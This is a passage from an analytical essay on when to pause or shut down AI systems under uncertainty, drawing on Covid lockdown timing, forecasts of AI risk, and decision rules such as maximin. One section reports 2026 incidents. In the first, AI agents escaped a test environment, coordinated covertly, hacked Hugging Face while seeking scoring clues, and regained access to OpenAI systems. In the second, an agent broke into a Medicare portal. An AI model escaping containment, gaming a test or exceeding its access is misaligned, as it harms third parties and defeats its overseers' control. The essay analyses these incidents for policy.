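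The choice between launching now and never launching is also artificial, and most of the paper is about when to launch. Another year of safety research lowers the risk, but some people die in that year whom an earlier launch might have saved. In the basic timing model, about 2.5% of people die each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 2.5% of its current value. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best plan is to wait about nine years, until the risk is down to roughly 19%. The wait is shorter if research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

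But the death rate in that model is too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, a third of the model's rate. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying in any year, whereas most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. With a rate of 0.8%, waiting is worthwhile under the same rule until the risk has fallen to about 7%. The rate will rise as today's population ages, so a better threshold probably lies between 7% and 19%.

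For people who also count future generations, the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war, ends humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, then under the rule they should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1%, which would take nearly 40 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier calculation of this type, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish decision-makers should accept a higher risk.

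These arguments are about delays of years, and the calculation is quite different for an emergency pause. If everyone got access to life-saving AI a month later, about 5.1 million people who might otherwise have lived would die, or one in 1,600 of those alive. A month's pause would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Stopping a single system would cause fewer deaths than this, because other systems would continue the research. New medicines also need clinical trials, which take years whether or not the AI is stopped.

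Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause comes from more detailed models, in which researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. The best pause often lasts months or a few years. In one version, developers start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They then run tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. If the system itself didn't improve, one pass would lower the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. Developers should launch early if the passes accumulate and wait longer if the failures do. The tests serve the same purpose as the ecologists in the forest example. As Bostrom points out, this approach works only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

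A pause can also go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to countries or companies that take less care. Computers and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Bostrom also worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. Something like this happened to American nuclear power. After 1978, the US regulator didn't approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. Nobody decided on a 34-year pause, and high costs and weak demand were a large part of the cause.

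## Hazards that spread while officials wait for evidence

The value of waiting also depends on how much the hazard grows in the meantime. Half of any iodine-131 decays every eight days, so about 45% is gone after a week, whatever officials decide. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows fivefold in that time. Officials who spend a week collecting better measurements will therefore face a smaller problem at a reactor but a much larger one in a pandemic.

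### What a delay does

If a hazard doubles every d hours or days, a wait of w multiplies it by

$$2^{w/d}$$

*Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimated that, before people changed their behaviour, each infected person infected 0.41 others a day, while 12% of those infected recovered each day. At those rates, infections double about every 2.4 days, so delaying restrictions by five days roughly quadruples the number of infections when they start.

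Nobody has measured a doubling time for an AI system that copies itself, so any figure is hypothetical. If the copies doubled every four hours and officials took a day to decide, the number of copies would double six times, leaving 64 times as many as when they started. If officials took two days, there would be 4,096 times as many.

Hazards usually start spreading before officials hear about them. People who die of Covid-19 typically do so about three weeks after catching it, so an official who relies on the number of deaths sees the outbreak as it was three weeks earlier. If infections double every three days, they will have grown 128-fold in that time.

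No hazard keeps doubling forever. An epidemic slows when people become immune or stay at home, and a program that copies itself runs out of computers it can get into. The formula therefore describes only the early stage, and officials also need some idea of where the growth will stop. A program that can run on only 100 computers doesn't justify a national shutdown, however quickly it reaches all of them.

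### Two opinions from early 2020

Covid-19 is the best-documented case of officials having to act on poor data about a fast-growing hazard. By 26 January 2020, China had restricted the movement of tens of millions of people, and other countries were finding their first cases. That day, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) called for early limits on travel and contact. The note applies Taleb's ruin argument to the virus, but its more practical point is that cutting contacts slows an outbreak even if officials are wrong about how infectious or deadly the disease is.

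Norman and colleagues also thought that almost all the uncertainty was in the direction of a worse outcome. People travelled less during past epidemics, so estimates based on those epidemics understated how fast a new one would spread. A few people infect very many others, so the average number of infections per person tends to be too low when calculated from the first cases. Deaths occur well after infection, so early death rates look too low.

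Ioannidis (2020), a professor of medicine at Stanford, took nearly the opposite view in mid-March. In *A fiasco in the making?*, he warned of a "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco" because governments were making drastic decisions without knowing how many people had caught the virus. According to *The Ioannidis Affair*, a sympathetic opinion piece in Scientific American, he thought American deaths might be as low as 10,000 or approach levels last seen in the 1918 flu pandemic. He asked for better data, and other researchers accused him of missing the point while people were dying.

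He correctly saw, as Norman and colleagues had not, that early testing mostly found people who were already ill, so many mild infections went uncounted and the virus looked deadlier than it was. But American deaths passed 10,000 within three weeks of the essay and eventually exceeded a million. Deaths would total about 10,000 if 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died. The 0.3% was too low by perhaps a factor of two or three, but the 1% was much further off, since most Americans eventually caught the virus. Better data on how deadly an infection was would have corrected the smaller error. The larger one was in the number of infections, which was doubling every few days.

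*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* acknowledges that collecting evidence before acting is sometimes the best plan for an epidemic. But when an outbreak grows as fast as Covid-19 did, officials have "effectively no time to learn" before they must decide, so they have to suppress the outbreak first and learn afterwards.

The same study explains why acting as early as possible isn't always best. The right timing depends on officials' goals and how long they can sustain a measure. If they can impose only one lockdown of a few weeks, and they do it when hardly anyone has had the disease, the epidemic can start again as soon as the lockdown ends. Acting early on poor data therefore works best when officials can sustain the response or use the time to prepare a better one.

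### A lockdown one week earlier

Several groups have since estimated what faster action would have achieved. Pei and colleagues (2020) modelled the spread of the virus through American counties up to 3 May 2020. They estimated that imposing stay-at-home measures a week earlier would have avoided 56.5% of cases and 54% of deaths (range 44 to 64%), according to a summary by Johns Hopkins.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that acting a week earlier in England would have cut cases by 74% and prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June. The official inquiry into Britain's response gave a lower estimate in November 2025. Its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that a compulsory lockdown on or just after 16 March, instead of 23 March, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and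 19 recommendations*, 2025). Firstpost reported that this would have been a 48% reduction.

Under the simple formula, fivefold growth in a week would imply an 80% reduction. All three estimates are lower, partly because people were already changing their behaviour. The inquiry's estimate also covers only an earlier compulsory lockdown, whereas the estimate of 34,000 includes earlier voluntary distancing as well.

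Acting a week earlier could also have cut England's time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35, because fewer people would have been infected at the start and cases would have reached the same low level sooner. The inquiry similarly judged that restrictions before 16 March might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. A smaller response would have done less harm at Fukushima, but if these models are right, Britain could have reduced harm by responding earlier.

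Critics reject the models. David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University, argues in UnHerd (2025) that the inquiry ignored research on what lockdowns actually did. He cites a review of many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and a comparison showing that countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. He also cites Simon Wood's finding that infections in England were falling before each of the three national lockdowns. He adds that Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures and had one of the lowest excess death rates in western Europe.

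If Wood is right, the compulsory order didn't start the decline, and 23,000 is probably too high. But something must have reduced infections before 23 March, and the most likely cause is the voluntary changes of the previous week. Making those changes sooner would still have saved lives. Sweden's record is also stronger evidence against compulsion than against acting early. The comparison of countries is a more direct challenge to acting early, although governments that expected a bad outbreak had more reason to lock down early, which could hide a benefit of doing so.

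The evidence on American-style stay-at-home orders is also mixed. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order changed how long cases and deaths took to peak by only about a day overall. However, regions that acted late took noticeably longer to peak, and the study suggests that an order may do little good after a certain date.

The models have weaknesses that Paton doesn't mention. They assume people would have obeyed the rules as readily a week earlier, when far fewer had died. They also cover deaths only until early summer, so some of the deaths treated as avoided might only have been delayed until the next winter. Faster action probably would have saved many lives in the first wave, but a figure like 23,000 is much less certain than it looks.

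The lockdowns also did a lot of harm. British output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020, although frightened customers would have stayed away from many businesses anyway. The inquiry found that lockdown left "lasting scars", especially on children, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The inquiry criticised all four UK governments for failing to examine how closing schools would affect children's education and health, and for entering the first lockdown without a plan for leaving it. But it rejected the claim that they were wrong to lock down on 23 March.

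Paton objects that the inquiry never weighed these harms against the benefits. He cites several cost-benefit studies in which the harms were far larger, even on assumptions that favoured lockdown. Their results depend heavily on how many deaths lockdown prevented, which is disputed. Closing schools for months might be justified if lockdown halved Covid deaths, but hardly if it cut them by 3%.

Anyone who uses Covid-19 as a precedent for AI should therefore separate acting early from acting drastically. There is better evidence that early changes in behaviour helped than that the compulsory measures were worth the harm they caused.

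### The attack on Hugging Face

Nobody has yet had to stop an AI system that was spreading on its own. Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly people would notice one. Both involved autonomous AI systems, or agents, that OpenAI was using internally without the usual safeguards.

In July, AI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

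OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. One of them found a way to leave messages for the others. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours, 76 had. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of those had joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues to how the test was scored.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
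|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in an earlier run of the test; they advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents begin exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | Most of the agents involved stop running |
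| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and begins containment |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and its close relatives |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company took 11 days from the first message to notice that something was wrong, and 12 to begin containing it. By then the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face responded much faster, shutting the agents out about two days after they got in. Its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

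The June alert is the part of the story most relevant to the lesson about overreaction. Staff had linked the activity to the test and to messages between agents, and they let the run continue. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Stopping a test is about the least disruptive precaution an AI company can take, so it could do this for many false alarms, even though the one alert that mattered is easier to pick out afterward.

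OpenAI did pause some of its tests in early July, but this achieved little, because a pause only gives people time to fix the problems they understand. Engineers repaired the flaw they had found, but the managers who handled incidents hadn't grasped the importance of the messages. About a day after testing resumed, the agents were communicating again by another route.

The early counts also show how misleading a doubling time can be. The number of agents grew from 53 to 76 in three hours, which means it was doubling about every six hours. At that rate, millions of agents would have been taking part four days later. There were about 1,200, because the agents could recruit only from those that OpenAI had started. Many of the later arrivals came from batches that the company launched on 10 and 11 July.

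For this reason the attack doesn't establish that AI systems can sustain their own spread. An epidemic sustains itself when each infected person infects more than one other on average. The AI equivalent would be a system whose copies run on computers the developer can't switch off, and each start more than one new copy on average before anyone removes them. At Hugging Face, participation in a project spread, rather than copies of a system. Most of the activity ended when the agents' runs did, probably because some outside process stopped them, and nobody had to search for copies.

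A later event came closer. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain high-level access to one of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had started these agents too, but stopping the first group had clearly not undone everything it had done.

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can join a harmful project within hours, reach another company's systems and go unnoticed by their developer for days. How often this would happen outside a test is less clear. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. Wijk and colleagues did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To sort through the records, they relied heavily on one of the two AI models involved in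 the attack, so their counts are approximate.

### The Medicare breach

The other incident involved a single agent and took far longer to come to light. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access.

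Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delays through emails that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

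The agency therefore learned of the breach 12 weeks after it happened. As far as anyone knows, the delay did little further damage, because the agent had moved on and nothing was growing. The incident is evidence about w, the waiting time in the formula, but not evidence of self-sustaining spread. It is normal for an office email to sit unread for a day and a half, but a hazard that doubles every four hours would grow roughly 500-fold in that time.

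### When the response comes too late

Shutting a system down early is more valuable when a hazard spreads fast, because the hazard will soon be much larger. Fast spread also lowers e, the share of the loss that a late response averts.

An illustration shows how sharply e can fall. Suppose that one copy of a dangerous system has escaped and that the copies double every four hours. A shutdown costs $10 billion and has a 99% chance of removing each copy. Any copy that survives starts the spread again, so the shutdown averts the $10 trillion loss only if it removes them all. With N copies, the chance of that is

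$$e = 0.99^{N}$$

| Hours before the shutdown | Copies | Chance of removing them all | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 0.10% |
| 12 | 8 | 92% | 0.11% |
| 24 | 64 | 53% | 0.19% |
| 36 | 512 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 48 | 4,096 | practically zero | never worthwhile |

The threshold hardly moves during the first day. During the second, the shutdown goes from being well worth its $10 billion cost to being a waste of money. This calculation assumes that removing one copy does not affect the others. If they all run in one company's data centre, a single switch can stop all 4,096. OpenAI could still do this in July, which is why its slow response did less damage than it might have.

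Officials who catch the escape early still have to decide whether to wait for proof. Suppose that they will know for certain in a day whether it is real. Acting at once may waste C, the cost of the shutdown, on a false alarm. Waiting lets effectiveness fall from e₀ to e₁. With p as the probability that the escape is real and L as the loss, acting at once is better when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{(e_0-e_1)L}$$

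If the copies doubled every four hours, officials should act without proof if p is above about 0.2%. If the copies doubled every eight days, waiting a day would reduce the chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points, and officials should wait unless p is above 53%. The loss and the cost of the shutdown are the same in both cases, so the difference between the thresholds comes entirely from how fast the copies double.

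But in the four-hour case, if nobody notices the escape for two days, the shutdown will fail whether officials order it immediately or wait for proof, so no probability justifies it. People who call for drastic action because AI could spread quickly also have to show that the action would be quick enough.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions at RAND, a research institute, in which people playing senior US security officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The designers wrote that spread into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely it is. The exercise is more informative about delay, because participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China,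 terrorists or a rogue agent, and so first had to find out who was responsible. They concluded that the government needed a detailed response plan, better tools for analysing an attack and sturdier infrastructure before any crisis began.

Officials can also gain time by slowing the hazard. Only the ratio of w to d matters in the formula, so doubling the doubling time helps as much as halving the time needed to decide. Suppose a limit on how many new programs a system may start raises the doubling time from four hours to eight. After a day there are 8 copies instead of 64, and the chance of removing them all is 92% instead of 53%. If there is a 0.1% chance that the escape is real, an immediate shutdown isn't worthwhile, but the limit is worth up to about $4 billion because it lets officials wait a day for proof and still probably remove every copy.

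## Deciding when no one can estimate the probability

Every decision about AI described so far depended on an assumed probability. Radiation officials have much better numbers. Their estimate of cancer risk per sievert rests on decades of health records, especially those of atomic bomb survivors. Engineers have also had a way to estimate the chance of a reactor accident since 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the study divided a catastrophic failure into smaller ones, gave each a probability and combined them. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators then fail one time in a hundred, and operators then fail to restore cooling one time in ten. The core would overheat about once in 10,000 years.

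Such estimates can be badly wrong. At Fukushima the earthquake cut the outside power and caused the tsunami that flooded the generators, so two failures that look independent had the same cause. But engineers could find and correct that mistake because they knew the parts of a reactor and had records of how often each one failed. Nobody has a list of the events that would make up an AI catastrophe, and none has ever happened, so officials have many opinions but no frequency to work from.

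### What experts and forecasters estimate

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues, who ran the survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

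Two other exercises included superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had them debate AI experts for months in a tournament. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In a newer survey, from May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best people by 2030.

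| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | A tenth of humanity dead by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | A tenth of humanity dead by 2100 | 10% |

The medians differ partly because the questions differ, but people who answer the same question also disagree. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero. Few of them changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to be persuasive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals that range from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

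The estimate also depends on who is asked. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the researchers' question, but these models learned from what people have written, so their agreement with human experts isn't independent evidence.

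An official in an emergency needs to know the chance that one particular system is out of control tonight, given that a monitor has just raised an alarm. None of these figures provides that. A 10% risk by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about one in 260,000 a day, but the chance after an alarm depends mostly on how often the monitor is wrong. Estimates for a whole century are more relevant to rules that governments write in advance.

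### How good the forecasts have been

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and he began to wonder what "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He studied forecasting for the next two decades and found that people trained in combining information and avoiding common biases predicted better than specialists did. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who relies on estimates of catastrophic AI risk at all should prefer the superforecasters' lower figures to the AI experts' higher ones.

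Recent predictions about AI, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

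Some forecasts were mostly accurate, and others were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. The scenario *AI 2027*, which described a very fast route to superintelligence, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, first put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

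These scores cover only the first of the two judgements needed to estimate the risk: how capable AI will become, and how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe. In the 2026 survey, rapid progress raised the median expert's estimate for 2100 from 2% to 10%, so forecasters who underestimated progress probably also underestimated the overall risk by their own standards. Nobody has scored the second judgement, because nobody has yet seen whether such AI causes a catastrophe.

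Better forecasters may not be able to estimate the probability of extinction either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still have to find out how quickly that skill fades on less traditional ones. A question about extinction is very unlike a traditional one, such as who will win an election.

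### The argument against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of the extinction estimates. A forecaster can defend a probability by counting similar past events, but losing control of a superintelligent machine isn't much like the industrial revolution or the extinction of an animal species. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which people might still trust from a forecaster with a good record.

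A forecaster's good track record doesn't help here, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely worsens the forecaster's score. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does too, but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. This matters for AI because several of the action thresholds worked out earlier are well below 1%, and an official couldn't tell from any track record whether a forecaster who says 1% should have said 0.001%.

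Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for calling an event impossible is also unlimited if the event happens. Other biases might make estimates too low, and Todd's results suggest one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this possibility but set it aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom.

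They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high. That reply is correct, but it doesn't refute the point about the burden of proof. Governments do owe people a justification that those people could accept before taking something away from them. They owe a much fuller justification for a law that stops everybody from building AI than for an order that stops one company's system for a day.

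### Risk, bounded uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people tend to confuse two situations. Under risk, they know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, as in roulette. Under what is now called Knightian uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) adds a case in between, bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%. This is practically risk when the range is very narrow, such as 1.99% to 2%, and close to pure Knightian uncertainty when it is very wide, such as 1% to 99%.

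Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that every choice implies a probability. An official who leaves a system running when the action threshold is 0.2% behaves like someone who thinks the chance of disaster is below 0.2%. Milton Friedman therefore thought that economists could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

Sunstein agrees that choices imply such probabilities but doesn't think they mean much. He points out that an observer could also calculate probabilities from the decisions his dogs make about cars and strange noises. The philosopher Jon Elster made the same point with the example of a political scientist who, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on it.

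Both sides are partly right. The implied 0.2% describes the official's decision and is not evidence about the system. But declining to estimate doesn't let the official avoid the decision, since the system will be either on or off tomorrow. An official who says the probability is unknowable still has to give another reason for leaving it on.

Sunstein thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, because officials can usually set some limits. Even wide limits can settle a good deal. Suppose that officials agree only that an alarm about an AI system has between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of being real, and that the loss would be $10 trillion. The three responses priced earlier then come out differently:

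| Response | Share of loss averted | Action threshold | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited measure, $100 million | 10% | 0.01% | Yes, anywhere in the range |
| Shutdown, $10 billion | 50% | 0.2% | Depends on the probability |
| Shutdown, $1 trillion | 50% | 20% | No, anywhere in the range |

The officials disagree by a factor of 100 about the danger, yet they have something to argue about only in the middle row.

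### Breakeven analysis

Sunstein recommends a similar method, breakeven analysis, for bounded uncertainty. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits will be somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, but nobody can say where. The government should adopt the rule, because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. In another of his examples, a new technology, such as some use of AI, will do $500 million of harm and bring between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits. Banning it would be a mistake for the same reason.

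These examples are easy because the ranges of cost and benefit don't overlap. Officials can't decide Sunstein's harder examples by comparing the ranges. In one, a technology has benefits of $900 million and might do any of a wide range of exceptionally serious harms, and no one can assign a probability to any of them. In another, the harms and the benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or far more, up to human extinction on one side. An AI shutdown is usually a case of this kind, since its benefit is zero if the system was under control and enormous if it wasn't.

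Using the action threshold, which is a breakeven probability, gets officials a little further because they only need to know whether the chance of disaster is above or below it. This approach also fails if they can't tell which, or if nobody can put a number on the loss, which was the difficulty behind the dismal theorem.

An old suggestion for such cases is to treat every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the outcomes are listed. If they are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is one in two. Splitting catastrophe into extinction and permanent disempowerment raises it to two in three, without any new information about AI.

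### Maximin and its three conditions

Another approach is to ignore probabilities and use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it in 2006 with a choice between two options. The first gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, the second looks much more sensible.

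Maximin would be a terrible rule for everyday life, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. Gardiner therefore defended it only under three conditions, taken from the political philosopher John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they give up by playing safe, and the worst outcome of the riskier option is unacceptable. He added that the threat must be realistic.

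AI seems to meet Gardiner's condition about probabilities, at least for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case for this, although they want to discourage drastic precautions. They argue that the estimates are worthless, but Gardiner requires the estimates to be worthless before precautions can take priority. The condition fails if officials can agree on limits for the probability. For instance, if they know that it lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would require them to accept any sacrifice to remove a danger that they know to be small.

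Extinction is clearly unacceptable, so the dispute is about whether it is realistic. As Sunstein notes, Gardiner's test requires at least a rough judgement of probability, because calling a threat unrealistic means calling it very unlikely. The surveys are poor evidence for any exact figure but better evidence that the threat is credible, since more than a third of the researchers who answered gave it at least a 10% chance. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. LeCun and others still disagree, and counting opinions doesn't prove them wrong.

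The hardest condition to meet is that people should care little about what they give up. Gardiner thought climate policy met it because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein replies that maximin would demand far deeper and faster cuts, which would raise energy prices and push people into poverty. He says that eliminating the worst cases for AI would likewise deprive people of extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also asks regulators to consider the best cases, which may include "miracles". A cure for most cancers would be one, and people who have a relative with cancer would care a great deal about giving it up.

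But the chance of a miracle, such as AI curing diseases, is as uncertain as the chance of a catastrophe, such as AI causing extinction. No one can consistently dismiss either as speculation while treating the other as certain. How much people give up also depends on the precaution. A permanent ban on advanced AI would give up every miracle. Pausing one system for a week, while researchers keep using other systems to study the same diseases, would delay some cures slightly. Gardiner's condition therefore fails for the ban but may well hold for the pause.

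Maximin also fails to support a permanent ban if AI could prevent a pandemic or a war that would otherwise end humanity. The worst outcome is then extinction with or without the ban, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. In the 2026 survey, even experts who imagined rapid AI progress attributed only about two-thirds of the century's catastrophic risk to AI, and the rest to other causes.

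### Sunstein's objections and his own view

Sunstein considers four objections to maximin, from weakest to strongest. One is that it is trivial, because everyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown danger of catastrophe, with or without a theory. But real precautions are expensive, so the question is whether to follow maximin even when people care a great deal about the cost.

Another objection, which economists raised against Rawls, is that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would follow the rule. Such a person would turn down a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life because of a 0.0001% chance of a terrible one. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people know the probabilities, and under Knightian uncertainty they don't. He also rejects the claim that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist, for the reason his Labradors illustrate. He gives most weight to the objection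 that Knightian uncertainty is rare, but he adds that exotic cases do arise and that people are living with some of them now.

He thinks whether to use maximin depends on how much worse the worst case is and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Officials following maximin would ban it, which would be silly, because a country can easily absorb a $10 million loss. Maximin makes much more sense if people could die in the worst case and the gains are similar either way. Officials can often judge this without probabilities, as long as they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

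He also imagines a society that faces as many as a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser disasters with known probabilities, some as high as 90%. If it spends its money on eliminating the catastrophes first, it may have none left for the disasters that are very likely to happen.

Sunstein has become more cautious about maximin. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005), he called it an appealing rule whenever uncertainty is present, and particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. By 2024 he thought no simple rule could settle the hardest cases. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

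### Elster and nuclear power

In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster used maximin against nuclear power. He said the rule is right when people can identify the worst case and the alternatives have equally good best cases, and that people under uncertainty should act as if the worst were bound to happen. Sunstein thinks the logic holds up well but the example looks badly out of date, as does Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops. Two careful philosophers applied a sound rule to technologies that turned out to be much less dangerous than they feared, which should worry anyone who applies it to AI.

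Hindsight alone doesn't prove Elster wrong, because a disaster with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. But some of his mistake was visible in 1983. The Reactor Safety Study had given rough probabilities for reactor accidents eight years earlier. The amount of fuel in a reactor also limited the damage an accident could do. Chernobyl, in 1986, was close to the worst accident a power reactor can have, and it came nowhere near ending civilisation.

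Elster's more serious mistake was in how he judged the alternatives to nuclear power. Countries that didn't build nuclear plants mostly burned coal and gas, which kill people through air pollution every year and warm the climate. Elster also wrote that sun, wind and water were too uncertain to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein asks what probability judgement lay behind that sentence. Although Elster had set probabilities aside when judging reactors, he relied on an unstated one when judging the alternatives, and it proved badly wrong.

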